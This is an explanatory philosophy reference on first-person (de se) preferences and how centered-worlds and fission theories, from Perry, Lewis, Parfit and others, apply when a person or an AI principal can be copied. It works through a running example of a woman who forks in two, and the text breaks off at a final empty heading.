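# Satisfying first-person preferences when the person who holds them can be copied

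## First-person preferences and the problem that copying creates

A first-person preference is one that its holder would state with "I", "me" or "my", such as "I want to keep my house" or "I want to get well". Ordinarily it is clear whom such a preference is about, because at most one later person carries on the holder's life and either gets what she wanted or doesn't. But if a machine could copy a mind, one person with a preference could become two people who both remember having it. It would then be unclear which of them the preference had been about, or whether it had been about both or neither.

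Philosophers have mostly treated such cases as puzzles about personal identity. But these cases are also a practical problem for an AI assistant, meaning a system that acts on behalf of a principal, which may be a person or another AI system. An assistant with a standing instruction to look after "my house" has to know who counts as "me", and its principal may be something that can be copied. *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026) points out that precise copies of most AI systems are already possible, then asks what would follow if some future AI systems were conscious persons.

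### Thinking about someone who happens to be you

The usual starting point is an example from Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail got thicker with each lap. Eventually he realised that he was the shopper he was chasing, stopped, and straightened the sack in his cart.

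Perry stopped because he acquired a new belief, but it is surprisingly hard to say which one. He already believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. The new belief can't just be "John Perry is making a mess" either, since a man who had forgotten his own name could believe that and keep pushing his cart. That belief explains why he stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which again contains "I". Perry tries a richer description, "the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi", but he would still have to believe that he himself was that philosopher. The description also might not fit him, if he had shaved and gone to a different chain, while his belief that he was making a mess would still be true.

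Philosophers sort such thoughts with three Latin labels. A thought is *de dicto* if it is about whatever fits a description. For example, someone who thinks the shortest spy must be good at hiding need not have a particular person in mind. A thought is *de re* if it is about a particular thing, however that thing is described. It is *de se* if it is about oneself as oneself.

Perry also has a case against treating a de se thought as just a de re thought whose object happens to be the thinker. In this case, mirrors at the ends of the aisle show him a reflection of his own reflection, which he takes for another shopper. He points and says, truly, "he is making a mess". He now has a de re belief about John Perry, but it would make him walk faster rather than stop.

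Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, extended the point with an example of two gods who live in the same world and know every true proposition, meaning every true claim about what the world is like. One god lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna. The other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If that is possible, Lewis argues, then there is more to know than what the world is like.

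Torre and Weber, in *What is Special about De Se Attitudes?*, report the complaint that Lewis's argument begs the question, because he describes the gods with his own technical term "proposition" and so assumes that knowing who you are is not knowing a proposition. They think the complaint is fair but limited, and restate the argument in terms of objective knowledge, meaning information anyone could have from any standpoint. Other sceptics hold that these cases are ordinary instances of Frege's puzzle, in which someone knows one thing under two names without realising it is the same thing, and so involve nothing special to the first person. Torre and Weber (2019), in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, answer that more objective information can clear up a Frege puzzle, whereas the gods already have all of it. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, still holds that there are essential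 indexicals, at least in the sense he first gave the term.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) raises a different worry, that the gods are too strange for us to trust anyone's intuitions about them, but notes that related everyday cases are easy to find. When a bear attacks John while David looks on, both men believe that the bear is attacking John. John curls into a ball and David runs for help because, although they agree about the world, they have different beliefs about their own place in it.

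### From belief to desire

Lewis extends the argument to desires. Suppose the two gods want to live in exactly the world they have, and neither cares which god he is. If one of them came to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would want more than before, but he would not want the world to be any different.

Suppose one person wants to lead and another wants to follow. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, both favour the same worlds, those in which the first leads and the second follows, yet their preferences differ. Conversely, two people can share a preference but favour different worlds. Suppose David Hume and Heimson, a deluded man who believes he is Hume, each want to have written Hume's *Treatise*. In one good sense they want the same thing, but only Hume's preference is satisfied.

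A preference's satisfaction condition is what has to be true for the preference to be fulfilled. For an impersonal wish, such as that mankind will someday live on five planets, we only need to look at the world to see whether the condition is met. *Getting What You Want* (2019) quotes a principle of this sort for reports of desire: if "N wants S" is true, then N has a desire that is satisfied in exactly the worlds where the proposition that S expresses is true. Applying this principle requires knowing which proposition S expresses. If S is "to live alone in my house", we can't know that without knowing whose living there would count.

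The philosopher W. V. Quine ran into this difficulty when considering a cat that is being chased by a dog and wants to be on the roof. Some possible worlds contain one such cat on a roof and another just like it in the dog's jaws. "Which cat is to be he?" Quine asked, in a passage that Lewis quotes. Quine proposed, but did not finally adopt, a remedy that used centered worlds. For him, a centered world was a possible world with a marked point in space and time, here a point inside the cat. Lewis revived the idea and suggested marking an inhabitant instead of a point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a centered world as a possible world together with an individual and a time in it, which is the sense used from here on. Copying would turn Quine's problem about possible lookalikes into a problem about actual lookalikes in the same room.

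### Ways of being copied

The simplest case to describe is a fork, in which two or more individuals, called successors, continue one earlier individual's mind. Philosophers call this fission. In *Personal Identity*, Parfit (1971) uses a version from David Wiggins in which surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into a new body. Both resulting people have his character and seem to remember his life. People have lived on with half their brain destroyed, so if only one half had made it into a new body, we would say the man survived. "How could a double success be a failure?" Parfit asks. But nothing makes the man one successor rather than the other, and he can hardly be both if they go on to live at opposite ends of the earth. Parfit concludes that identity is not what matters here. That view has its own consequences for preferences.

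Backup and restore seems to raise milder problems, because only one person exists at a time. *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* describes an AI person called Shriya who dies in a parachuting accident in August. A week later, a new Shriya is created from a backup made in March. She gets the old Shriya's possessions, but she also learns that in July she promised to give lectures in China. She cannot remember the promise and dreads giving the lectures. The essay suggests that perhaps she should go after a gap of five months, but maybe not after five years.

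This case is closer to a fork than it seems. If someone had installed the March backup in a second body straight away, there would have been two Shriyas, and the second would not be to blame for what the first did in July. The essay suggests that the restored Shriya could use this argument in her own defence, since her case differs only by a delay. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, discusses a similar scheme, in which technicians periodically record your mind and play the latest recording into a fresh body if you die. He too treats this as a fission, which he dates to the moment of recording. If Lewis is right, any wish a person forms after her last backup belongs to a branch that the restored person was never on.

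Parallel instances may have no moment of division. An instance is one of several running processes that share a mind, a program or a set of model weights (the learned numbers that determine how an AI model behaves). In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest that related instances might have collective rights and responsibilities, for example over intellectual property or a reputation. They compare this to the way we hold a later part of a person responsible for what an earlier part did, and two instances could be more alike than the same person at twenty and at seventy.

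Minds might also merge, which could preserve some preferences and cancel out opposing ones. Parfit imagines a student who can disconnect the halves of his brain at will. Near the end of a maths exam, he splits his mind, tries a different method with each half, then reunites it and writes up the better answer. He remembers working out each calculation while unaware of the other. Fusing two strangers would be more complicated. If one likes Palladio and means to visit Venice, and the other likes Giotto and means to visit Padua, the resulting person can do both. If one always votes Labour and the other always votes Conservative, Parfit expects the resulting person to be a floating voter.

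Any of these might happen without the person noticing. Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone could copy a digital mind against its will, invisibly, inside a private computer. The copy would wake with all its old beliefs about "my house" and "my job" and no reason to doubt them. Perry describes a similar case, Rip Van Winkle, who sleeps for twenty years and wakes in the same belief states, still thinking he is a young man. Because his situation has changed, most of what he now believes about himself is false.

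### Mara

We can compare the different accounts using one case. Mara tells her assistant that she wants to be free of pain, to live alone in her house, and to be the one who finishes her novel. At noon she forks, and two people, Left and Right, wake up in new bodies that are exactly alike. Each has Mara's character and her memories up to noon, and nobody else continues her mind. Each tells the assistant that she is Mara and that it already knows what she wants.

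If they wake in matching rooms, they are also in much the same position as Lewis's gods. Each can read a complete account of the procedure, know that one of them is Left and the other Right, and still wonder which one she is.

The assistant can satisfy the wish about pain with little difficulty by arranging treatment for both women. As long as there is enough medicine, relieving Left's pain does not leave Right worse off, and the wish is satisfied whichever woman "I" referred to.

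Mara's wish to live alone in the house is harder to satisfy. Only one of Left and Right can live there alone, and if both move in, neither does. Alternating weeks would give each of them only part of what Mara asked for. A second, identical house would not satisfy her wish, because the wish is de re about the building (she meant that particular house) as well as de se about the occupant (she wanted to live there herself).

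Mara's preference about the novel can't be satisfied either, but for a different reason, which is that she wanted to be the only one to finish it. A manuscript is easy to copy, so Left and Right could each write an ending, or they could write the last chapter together. Either way there would be two finishers, and no amount of money would change that.

Suppose the assistant gives Left the house and lets Right finish the book. How many of her three wishes Mara got depends on how we read "I". If it is enough for each wish to come true for at least one successor, she got all three. If "I" meant Left, she got the first two, and if it meant Right, she got the first and the third. If each wish had to come true for both successors, she got only the first. If "I" no longer refers to anyone, it is hard to see how she got any of them.

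### Five tests

In this reference, a "reading" is any account of what "I" contributes to a preference. A reading's stability under copying is how well it does on the five tests below, which are original to this reference but based on problems in the literature.

1. Does the preference have a definite satisfaction condition before and after the fork? Lewis holds that before a fork a single thought does the thinking for both of the people who will later part. It therefore cannot be a wish on behalf of one of them and not the other, and someone who knows the fork is coming cannot have the plain singular wish "let me survive". A reading might give a clear verdict once Left and Right are standing in front of the assistant and still leave nothing definite for Mara to have wanted at eleven o'clock.

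2. Does the reading still work if the fork goes unnoticed? Where nobody expects the fork, Lewis grants that people do have the singular wish, but says that nothing can satisfy it. The "me" in it is like an improper description, as "the author" would be for a book with two authors. Had Mara known, she could have rephrased her wishes in the plural. If someone copies her in her sleep, she never gets the chance.

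3. Would the person before the fork endorse what the reading directs afterwards? Tossing a coin for the house gives a definite result, and Mara might have hated the idea. Parfit comes near this problem in a footnote about a man torn between duty and desire. He cannot escape by planning to do his duty as one successor and to please himself as the other, since the successor assigned to duty would face the same dilemma. Parfit's worry is whether successors will keep to a plan, and the test asks whether the original person would have agreed to it. An arrangement for Left and Right could go wrong in either way.

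4. Can an assistant hold the content without "I" shifting to the assistant? On the simplest model of communication, a speaker passes a state of mind to a hearer unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why that fails for "I". When Muhammad Ali says "I am the greatest", he wants people to believe it of him, and not each of themselves. An assistant that took over Mara's third wish unchanged would want to finish the novel itself. The usual repair is to put the speaker's name in place of "I", but from noon on there are two women who answer to "Mara".

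5. Does copying alone leave the weight of a claim unchanged? Bostrom and Shulman argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the making of such minds. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, discuss digital minds with superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence, and mass production is one way such claims could arise. This is probably the most disputable of the tests, because Bostrom and Shulman also hold that two runs of one program produce twice as much conscious experience as one. If so, two successors in pain really do give the assistant more to relieve than one did. Votes and houses are different. If Left made nine copies of herself before anyone had settled who gets the house, a head count would give her side ten votes out of eleven.

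## The centered-worlds account of first-person desire

Someone who wants to be healthy and wealthy wants to be a certain way herself, and she may not care much what the rest of the world is like. Lewis took this as the model for all desire. On his account, every desire is a desire to have some property, and it is satisfied if the person has that property. He counts any set of possible beings as a property, so even being taller than every Swede who ever lived is one.

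Wishes about the world then become a special case of wanting to have a property. Someone who wishes that a certain glue dissolved in acetone wants the property of living in a world where it does. Each claim about the world corresponds to exactly one such property, so restating the wish this way preserves its content. Most of what people want for themselves can't be restated as a wish about the world, because it is true of some inhabitants of a world and false of others.

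Lewis prefers properties partly because he thinks the point of saying what someone believes or wants is to describe the state of her head and what it will cause her to do. If two people's heads match in every relevant way, they should count as wanting the same thing. This applies directly to copying, since Left and Right wake up with matching heads. If we said that one wants Left to have the house and the other wants Right to have it, we would be attributing different desires to them even though nothing in their heads differs. On Lewis's account, they both want to live alone in that house.

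### Mara's house in triples

We can put the same idea in terms of centered worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy represents a centered world as a triple (w, t, i) of world, time and individual. Each property corresponds to the set of triples in which i has that property at t in w, so wanting the property amounts to favouring that set.

Desires also come in degrees. Decision theorists represent these with a utility function, which assigns each possibility a number according to how much the agent wants it. The possibilities are usually whole worlds. Lewis uses centered worlds instead and leaves the rest of decision theory almost unchanged. To find the value of an option, we multiply the utility of each centered world that might result by its probability and add up the products.

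Lewis's example shows why whole worlds are too coarse to capture some desires. Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac borrowed from Perry, is lost in a library. He has worked out that he is either in Stanford's library, where the way out is down, or in Harvard's Widener library, where it is up. He also knows that each library has one lost amnesiac. Suppose both men go down. That is good for Lingens if he is the man at Stanford and bad if he is the man at Harvard, but the two cases are in the same world, about 3,000 miles apart, as Lewis puts it.

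Mara wishes to live alone in her house. Let H be the set of triples (w, t, i) in which i lives alone in that particular house from t onward. If we ignore her other wishes, we can let U(w, t, i) be 1 if the triple is in H and 0 otherwise. At one o'clock, an hour after the fork, the assistant could bring about any of three worlds.

| World | Utility with Left at the center | Utility with Right at the center |
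|---|---|---|
| A: Left gets the house | U(A, 1 pm, Left) = 1 | U(A, 1 pm, Right) = 0 |
| B: Right gets the house | U(B, 1 pm, Left) = 0 | U(B, 1 pm, Right) = 1 |
| C: both move in | U(C, 1 pm, Left) = 0 | U(C, 1 pm, Right) = 0 |

Left and Right have the same desire, H, and the same utility function, U, but they can't both get what they want because no world puts both of them in H at once. Ninan's *Self-Location and Other-Location* gives the corresponding rule for belief. Two people who each believe "a bear is attacking me" believe the same thing, even if one of them is really facing a man in a bear suit. The belief is true for a person if her center, the triple of her world, time and self, is in the set of centers that represents the belief. If we apply the same rule to desire, satisfaction depends on both the set H, which Left and Right share, and the center at which we check it, which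 is different for each of them.

While they are still in their matching rooms, neither knows which woman she is. If each thinks it equally likely that she is Left or Right, then world A is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½ to her, and so is world B, so neither minds who gets the house. Once they find out, their desires are the same as before, but they are now competing, because Left values A at 1 and B at 0, and Right does the reverse.

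Suppose Mara also wants the river near her house to stay clean. In any given world, that wish comes true for everyone who has it or for no one. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls such contents "boring". It calls contents like H, which can hold for one inhabitant of a world and fail for another, "interesting". Only interesting contents can bring Left and Right into conflict, and they don't always do so, since both women can be free of pain.

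### Whole people or moments

So far the individual at the center has been a whole person, with the time given separately. Lewis preferred to put a temporal stage of the person at the center. He imagines finishing the year's graduate admissions, sitting down by the fire and thinking "Thank goodness that's over!" All his earlier stages knew just as well when the work would end, but they were still unhappy. He concludes that the contented stage wants, and has, the property of coming after the end of admissions.

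In an ordinary life, we can usually switch between talking about a person at a time and talking about a stage. A stage can have wishes about the future by having wishes about later stages. For example, Nolan (2005), in *Selfless Desires*, suggests that wanting the train to come soon could be a stage's desire that little time separate it from the stage present when the train arrives.

The choice of what to put at the center starts to matter when a life branches. On Lewis's view, the two people who will go on as Left and Right already share Mara's body and thoughts that morning. If we put whole people at the center, a single wish at eleven o'clock belongs to both of them. If the assistant later gives Left the house, that wish is satisfied for Left but not for Right.

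If we put a stage at the center, the eleven o'clock wish has only one holder. But a stage lasts for a moment and can't live anywhere "from now on", so we have to restate the wish in terms of its later stages. Did Mara want at least one line of later stages to live alone in the house, or did she want this of every line? On the "at least one" version, giving the house to Left satisfies her. On the "every" version nothing could, since the house can't have two sole occupants. Mara never had to choose between these versions, because in a life without forks they come to the same thing. (In his work on survival, Lewis distinguishes weak and strong plural desires along these lines.)

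### What Liao finds unsettled

Liao (2012) argues in *What Are Centered Worlds?* that none of the usual ways of picking out a center always works. Besides a stage or a person, a center can be given by a place and a time, an approach that goes back to Quine. Suppose a conscious ghost had occupied exactly the same space as Perry when he realised he was the messy shopper. Perry's belief would be true of him and false of the ghost, but the coordinates would not distinguish them.

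Giving a person and a time instead doesn't always pick out one individual. If an older Perry travels back and stands elsewhere in the supermarket, "John Perry, at that moment" fits two men, only one of whom is making a mess. Measuring time by how far each has got through his own life doesn't solve the problem, because we can also imagine someone who feels one unchanging pain forever and whose moments are all alike. Liao generalises from these cases that, for any incomplete list of features, two individuals could match on everything listed and differ on something else.

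That leaves two options. We could define a center by a complete list of features, but this would be circular for anyone who follows Lewis in defining properties as sets of possible individuals. Or we could leave centers undefined and treat the possible individual as basic. Liao prefers the second option and thinks Lewis probably held it too. This leaves centers somewhat mysterious, but Liao says we should expect that if learning who you are is more than learning a list of facts about someone.

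Copying could produce less exotic versions of these cases. If we say that Mara survives as both Left and Right, then "Mara, at one o'clock" fits two women, just as "John Perry" fitted two men. Two instances running on one computer might share a location, much as Perry and the ghost do. Treating centers as basic avoids the contradiction, but an assistant would still need an ordinary label, such as a body or a room, to track which individual it was serving.

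### Which one will I be?

Before the fork, Mara may feel that all this leaves a question unanswered. She can know everything the surgeons know and still wonder which of the two she will be.

Ninan (2009), in *Persistence and the First-Person Perspective*, takes this feeling seriously. He starts from an observation by the philosopher Simon Blackburn. Suppose you are about to undergo the brain division that Parfit describes, and one successor will wake up in a green room and the other in a red room. When you imagine this, there seem to be three possible outcomes: you wake up and see green, you wake up and see red, or you never wake up. Yet the physical and psychological facts are the same in all three.

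Ninan has two objections to the idea that who you are in the future is an extra fact beyond those. First, it conflicts with physicalism, the view that the physical facts fix all the others. Second, it means that someone could watch a man called Sam go through the operation, examine his brain and both of the resulting people as closely as she liked, and still be unable to find out what had happened to him. Ninan finds it hard to believe that there is anything left to find out.

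Ninan's alternative starts from the difference between imagining something from the outside and from the inside. You can imagine a football game as a spectator, or the same game as either quarterback. Since the game is the same, the difference must be in the center. He proposes that imagining from the inside is evidence about centered possibilities, or ways *you* could be, and imagining from the outside is evidence about ways the *world* could be.

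Ninan then assumes that three things coincide before the operation: one that will go on in the green room, one that will go on in the red room, and one that will end. Putting each at the center in turn gives three centered worlds. The worlds can be physically identical, and an observer who knows all about Sam's brain and the right theory of survival has nothing left to discover. Ninan also sketches a version that avoids so many coinciding things, in which the center is a function that picks out an object at each time and may pick out different objects before and after the fork.

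One objection is that we can also imagine different outcomes from the outside. We can easily tell one story in which Sam wakes up in the green room, and another in which he dies and two new people wake up. Ninan replies that many philosophers find the inside version much more compelling. Anyone who doesn't, he says, still has a reason to give up the outside judgments, since they are the ones that conflict with physicalism. This reply will probably only persuade people who already accept physicalism.

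Ninan's view makes sense of Mara's hope that she will be the one who ends up in the house as a hope to be at one center and not another. But the hope has no single result. If the assistant gives Left the house, the hope comes true for one of the individuals who shared Mara's morning and fails for the others. So Ninan explains why it seems to Mara that she could end up either with the house or without it, but he doesn't supply a fact about which happened to her.

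### A privileged perspective

First-person realists think there is such a fact. Builes, in *Eight Arguments for First-Person Realism*, describes the position as the view that one's own perspective on the world is metaphysically special. Some philosophers similarly think the present moment is privileged, but only temporarily. A first-person realist thinks her perspective is privileged only subjectively, meaning from her point of view and not from other people's. In Caspar Hare's version, only the things you are directly aware of have a basic property of being present.

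This account handles forks simply. If Mara is about to split, Left's room could be present tomorrow, or Right's could, or neither. Each of these could be true even if the human being called Mara does not survive.

Builes also asks us to imagine two exactly similar planets, one of which is about to vanish. From the outside, it is hard to say whether there are two possibilities or one described twice. But if you live on one planet and your twin lives on the other, there seem to be two, and you care very much which planet vanishes. Lewis can say that there are two properties you might have. Builes thinks this falls short of the intuition that two things might *happen*.

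He makes a related point about torture. If you hear that someone from your home town will be tortured tomorrow, it seems that the answer to "will it be me?" must be a definite yes or no, and that nobody could change it by using the word "I" differently. Bodily and psychological continuity come in degrees, so theories based on them have trouble explaining this.

An obvious objection is that it would be a strange coincidence if I were the one privileged person. Builes replies that the same objection applies to privileging the present moment or the actual world, and many philosophers are willing to privilege those. Some realists soften the view by giving each person a separate world in which that person is privileged, but Builes notes a worry that this loses the idea that I am special in an absolute sense.

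To metaphysically minded readers, first-person realism seems to fit the experience of facing a fork better than Lewis's account does, and it would give Mara's wish a definite result. But it wouldn't help her assistant. Left and Right will each say that hers is the privileged perspective. Builes holds that the privileged person can know she is privileged through her own experience, but the assistant has no access to that experience. For everyone except Mara, what happened to her would be as hidden as the fact Ninan objected to in Sam's case.

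### Worlds with nobody at the center

Nolan objects that Lewis's account can't rank worlds in which the person doing the ranking doesn't exist, because a triple needs an individual who exists in its world. But people care about such worlds too. Nolan compares a world in which his parents stay together, happy but childless, with one in which someone kidnaps them and tortures them to death six months before his conception. He much prefers the first, although he exists in neither.

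Lewis himself remarked that, on his account, a saintly crusader who wants to live in a world without avoidable misery is something like a snob who wants to live in a better part of town. Nolan takes this as a sign that something is wrong with the account, because wanting there to be no misery is different from wanting not to be around when there is. He calls the second desire "cosmic squeamishness". He also describes Sadsack, who wants never to have existed. This wish is intelligible, but no triple could satisfy it.

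A defender of Lewis could say that this makes no difference in practice, because anyone making a decision already exists. Nolan agrees that the simpler model is good enough for some purposes, but he thinks the difference shows up in what people regret and sometimes in what they choose. He guesses that, if offered a way never to meet anyone poor, people who only want to live in a world without poverty would be more likely to accept than people who want there to be no poverty.

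Turner (2009), in *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, tries to keep Lewis's account by changing the rule for when a desire fits a world. The natural rule is that the person must have the desired property *in* that world, so she must exist there. Turner instead combines the person with the property to form a claim, and asks whether that claim correctly describes the world from the outside. Sadsack's desire not to exist gives the claim "Sadsack does not exist", which correctly describes worlds without Sadsack, so the desire fits those worlds. Similarly, if Turner wishes for world peace, his wish fits every peaceful world, including those he isn't in.

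This seems to answer Nolan, since the crusader no longer has to be in the better world for her wish to fit it, but only if we drop the requirement that the individual in a triple live in its world. In *Centering and self-ascription*, Schwarz instead puts something else at the center, such as a rock, which can have the property of being in a world with no sentient life. That works for wishes about the world, but Schwarz is unsure whether anyone has an irreducibly first-person desire not to exist.

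Suppose Mara's copying goes wrong at noon and leaves no successor. Nolan distinguishes wanting not to exist any more from wanting never to have existed, and says that Lewis can easily handle the former. Lewis's account can handle Mara's case too, because she existed at eleven and we can check her wishes with her eleven o'clock self at the center. Her wish to live in the house from then on fails, but her wish about the river can still come true.

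The difficulty comes back if the assistant checks her wishes at one o'clock, when there is no Mara to put at the center. Turner's method was meant for worlds, but we can extend it to times by asking whether "Mara lives alone in the house" is true at one o'clock. It is false, as we would expect. Her wish to be free of pain is harder to assess. It is satisfied after the accident if it only requires that "Mara is in pain" be false, but not if it requires her to be alive and comfortable. Mara surely meant the second, so an assistant using Turner's method would have to include her existence as a condition of the wish.

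### Results on the five tests

After the fork, the account does well on the first test, which asks for a definite satisfaction condition. Left's wish comes true if Left lives alone in the house, and Right's comes true if Right does. Before the fork, the result depends on what we put at the center. If the center is a whole person, Mara's wish has two holders and may have two results. If the center is a stage, we need to know whether one line of later stages is enough to satisfy the wish, and Mara may never have had a view about that.

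An unnoticed fork causes little trouble for the successors. If someone copies Mara in her sleep, Left and Right each wake up wanting H, and whether Left gets it doesn't depend on her knowing about Right. But the wish Mara had when she went to bed is just as unclear as if she had known she would be copied.

The third test is whether Mara would endorse what happens afterwards, and the account gives a partial answer. Suppose we put whole people at the center and Mara thinks she is equally likely to go on as either woman. She then values worlds A and B at ½ each and world C at 0, so she would want the assistant to give the house to one of them rather than let both move in. The stage version gives the same result if one line is enough for her. But neither version favours Left over Right, and U doesn't cover how Mara would feel about choosing between them with a coin toss.

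The account fails the fourth test unless we add something. As Holton (2005) points out in lecture notes on Lewis, the first-person element is in the attitude, not its content. H has no "I" in it, so an assistant that simply came to want H would want the house for itself. It could avoid this by storing H with a center and trying to bring about worlds in which *Left* is in H. This works once Left has spoken for herself. If Mara gave the instruction before noon, the assistant would still have to decide which center to use.

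The fifth test is whether copying alone changes the weight of a claim. Lewis's account has no rule for adding up utilities across people, so an assistant would have to supply one. If it summed them, making more copies would increase the total at stake for pain relief and for the river, but not for the house, because only one person can live there alone. If the assistant held a lottery with equal chances for everyone, Left could still reduce Right's chances by copying herself, but she would also reduce her own, since each copy would want the house for herself.

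## What a desire to survive means before a split

Before noon Mara also wants to survive, a wish most people would put ahead of her other three. Lewis and Parfit disagreed about what that wish can mean for someone who is about to fork, and their dispute bears on everything else she wants.

In *Survival and Identity* (1976), Lewis tried to keep two ideas about what matters in survival. The first is that what matters is mental continuity and connectedness, the way a person's later memories, beliefs and traits grow out of her earlier ones. The second is the commonsense idea that what matters is identity, so that I survive only if someone in the future is me. A split seems to force a choice between them, and Parfit gave up the second.

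Lewis thought he could keep both by looking at stages. Two stages are R-related if they have the right mental continuity and connectedness, and I-related if they belong to the same person. Lewis claims that these are the same relation. A person is then a maximal set of R-related stages, meaning a set that we can't extend with another stage. Without "maximal", Mara's thirties would count as a person. Left's afternoon is not R-related to Right's, so no person includes both. Instead, there are two overlapping people who share every stage until noon and then part, and nobody stops existing. We say there is one woman in the room at eleven for the same reason we say a walker has one road to cross where two roads run together.

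### The wrong person

Parfit replied in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, in the same 1976 volume. His objection is easiest to see in a case Lewis later used to state it. Two people, C1 and C2, share their stages before a fork, but C1 dies soon afterwards and C2 lives for many years. In Mara's case, suppose Left dies at ten past twelve and Right lives another forty years.

At eleven, Left's present stage is R-related to Right's old age, so by the first idea Left has what matters in survival. The two stages are also I-related, since both belong to one person. Parfit asks, "But isn't this the wrong person?", because the person they both belong to is Right, not Left.

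Parfit thinks Lewis goes wrong in treating "will this person have that future stage?" as equivalent to "does that future stage belong to the same person as her present one?" The two questions have the same answer only if people never share stages. If Left and Right share a present stage, that stage and Right's old age both belong to Right, although Left will never be old. On the common-sense view, the stages that matter to me must be stages of *me*, and Lewis has shown only that they are stages of someone who shares my present stage. Parfit also finds it strange to count two people in the morning only because of what happens at noon. He compares this to claiming that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945.

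### "Let us survive"

In his 1983 postscript, Lewis grants that if C1 had wanted C1 to live for a long time, he would not have got what he wanted. But he denies that C1 could have wanted exactly that, since C1 and C2 share every thought they have before the fork. The nearest they can come to the ordinary wish is a plural one, "let us survive", which has two forms:

- weak: let at least one of us survive
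- strong: let all of us survive

If Left dies at ten past twelve, the weak wish comes true and the strong one doesn't. Lewis thinks our desire to survive is mainly the weak one. Left and Right share their morning desires, so if Left had the strong wish, Right had it too, and it went unfulfilled for both. Yet Right lives for forty years and clearly has what matters in survival. This argument seems incomplete, since Right could have what matters without getting everything she wanted.

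Lewis's other argument treats the mind-recording scheme as a kind of survival insurance. The scheme satisfies only the weak wish, because the person who stays in the old body dies. Lewis concludes that your desire is mainly weak if the scheme would leave you fairly content, or if your only worries would be about the new body. People will probably differ about this, but the test is useful, and we can apply it to other wishes.

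An unexpected fork leaves the two people with a singular wish that nothing can satisfy. But Lewis argues that C2's desire to survive is satisfied, so it can't have consisted only of the singular wish. C2 must also have had the weak wish without ever thinking it. The rest of us must have it too, since a person who will never fork could have the same thoughts. Lewis doesn't find this mysterious, because we have many desires we never think about, such as the desire not to suffer some torture too fiendish to imagine. If he is right, Mara wanted something definite even if someone copies her in her sleep.

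A reader of Lewis's work on desire might expect an easier solution. If desiring is wanting to have a property, why can't C1 and C2 both want the property of surviving, each for himself? Lewis replies that on his theory the stage does the wanting, and not the lasting person, whom he calls a continuant. The stage could want either of two properties:

- "being such that the unique continuant of which it is a stage survives"
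- "being such that some continuant of which it is a stage survives"

Before a split, the stage belongs to two continuants, so it can't have the first property. It has the second as long as at least one of them survives.

### Depending on someone else's fate

Awkwardly, the weak reading implies that if Left dies at ten past twelve, her desire to survive is still satisfied because Right survives. Roache (2010) reports in *Fission, cohabitation, and the concern for future survival* that the philosopher Theodore Sider complained that this takes Lewis far from the common sense he wanted to preserve. Williams (2011) writes in *Part-Intrinsicality* that, normally, whether you survive seems to depend on what goes on with you and not on your surroundings.

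In *All the World's a Stage*, Sider (1996) describes a man who splits into Fred and Ed. Someone then tortures Fred while Ed lies in the sun in Hawaii. If what happens to Fred matters to Ed before the split, then Ed ought to fear something that will never happen to him. Lewis could reply that before the split Ed can't want anything for himself alone. But Sider thinks that something can matter to a person who is unable to want anything. For example, if a man in a coma will recover in a year and then be tortured, the coming torture is already bad for him.

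Two philosophers have tried to keep the idea of a shared morning while avoiding this consequence. According to Roache, Eugene Mills holds that the people who share a body before a fork have separate streams of consciousness that are exactly alike, and that when they say "let me survive", each means himself. Left's wish then fails and Right's comes true, but we have to accept that one head can contain two indistinguishable streams of thought.

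In *How to defend the cohabitation theory*, Langford (2007) aims to answer Parfit without that drawback. According to Roache's summary, he posits no second stream and adds a principle that only a person's own stages have what matters for her survival. This answers Parfit because Right's old age then doesn't give Left what matters for her survival. But the principle alone doesn't explain what a single shared thought could be a wish for.

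### Safe until noon

Roache thinks all these views fail for another reason. Ordinary people fear death because they could die at any time. But on these views, Left and Right exist only because of the fork. If a bus had killed Mara at half past eleven, only one person would have died, and Left and Right would never have existed. So neither of them could have died before noon, and neither can fear for her life that morning as we fear for ours.

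Roache compares Left and Right to someone whose survival God has guaranteed until Thursday and who must play Russian roulette on Friday. He might well worry about the game, but he would be greatly relieved to hear that it had moved to Wednesday, when it could not kill him. Most people would not be relieved, because they have no such guarantee. Roache argues that even if Left and Right survive the fork, we therefore learn nothing about what survival means to ordinary people.

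Baber (2014), in *Cohabitation and the Future*, replies that the same reasoning would guarantee everyone's survival. Suppose a woman dies at eighty. Her first forty years are only a part of the whole that she is. If she had died at forty, she would have been that part. She isn't that part, so she couldn't have died at forty. Baber concludes that people facing a fork have as much reason to worry as anyone else. Roache could answer that an ordinary person might have had a shorter life, whereas Left could not have existed at all without the fork. But followers of Lewis would also reject this claim about Left, because they think what might have happened to her depends on what happens to people like her in other possible worlds, including worlds where Mara never forks.

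Noonan (2023), in *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*, also defends the view that the people who separate at the fork already share the morning before it. He argues that before the fork, each can only think "we", meaning either "all of us" or "some of us", and that each can think "I" afterwards. Someone who isn't going to fork can use "I" all along, but he may not know that he won't fork.

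Noonan uses this to answer a puzzle from Jacob Ross. A man who has known nothing but torture must choose between two operations. The first leaves one successor, who faces ten more years of torture. The second leaves two successors, one facing ten years and the other nine, and a coin toss decides which gets which. Ross argues that if the man survives the second operation as one of the two, he can expect nine and a half years, which gives him a selfish reason to choose it, even though it only adds a second victim. Noonan replies that nobody can have that expectation. Before the operation, both people know that one of them will suffer for ten years and the other for nine, but neither can yet ask "will it be me?"

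If Noonan is right, Mara can't say at eleven that she has a one-in-two chance of getting the house, although we earlier said she could. Left and Right can each say it once they wake up in their matching rooms.

### One wish or two

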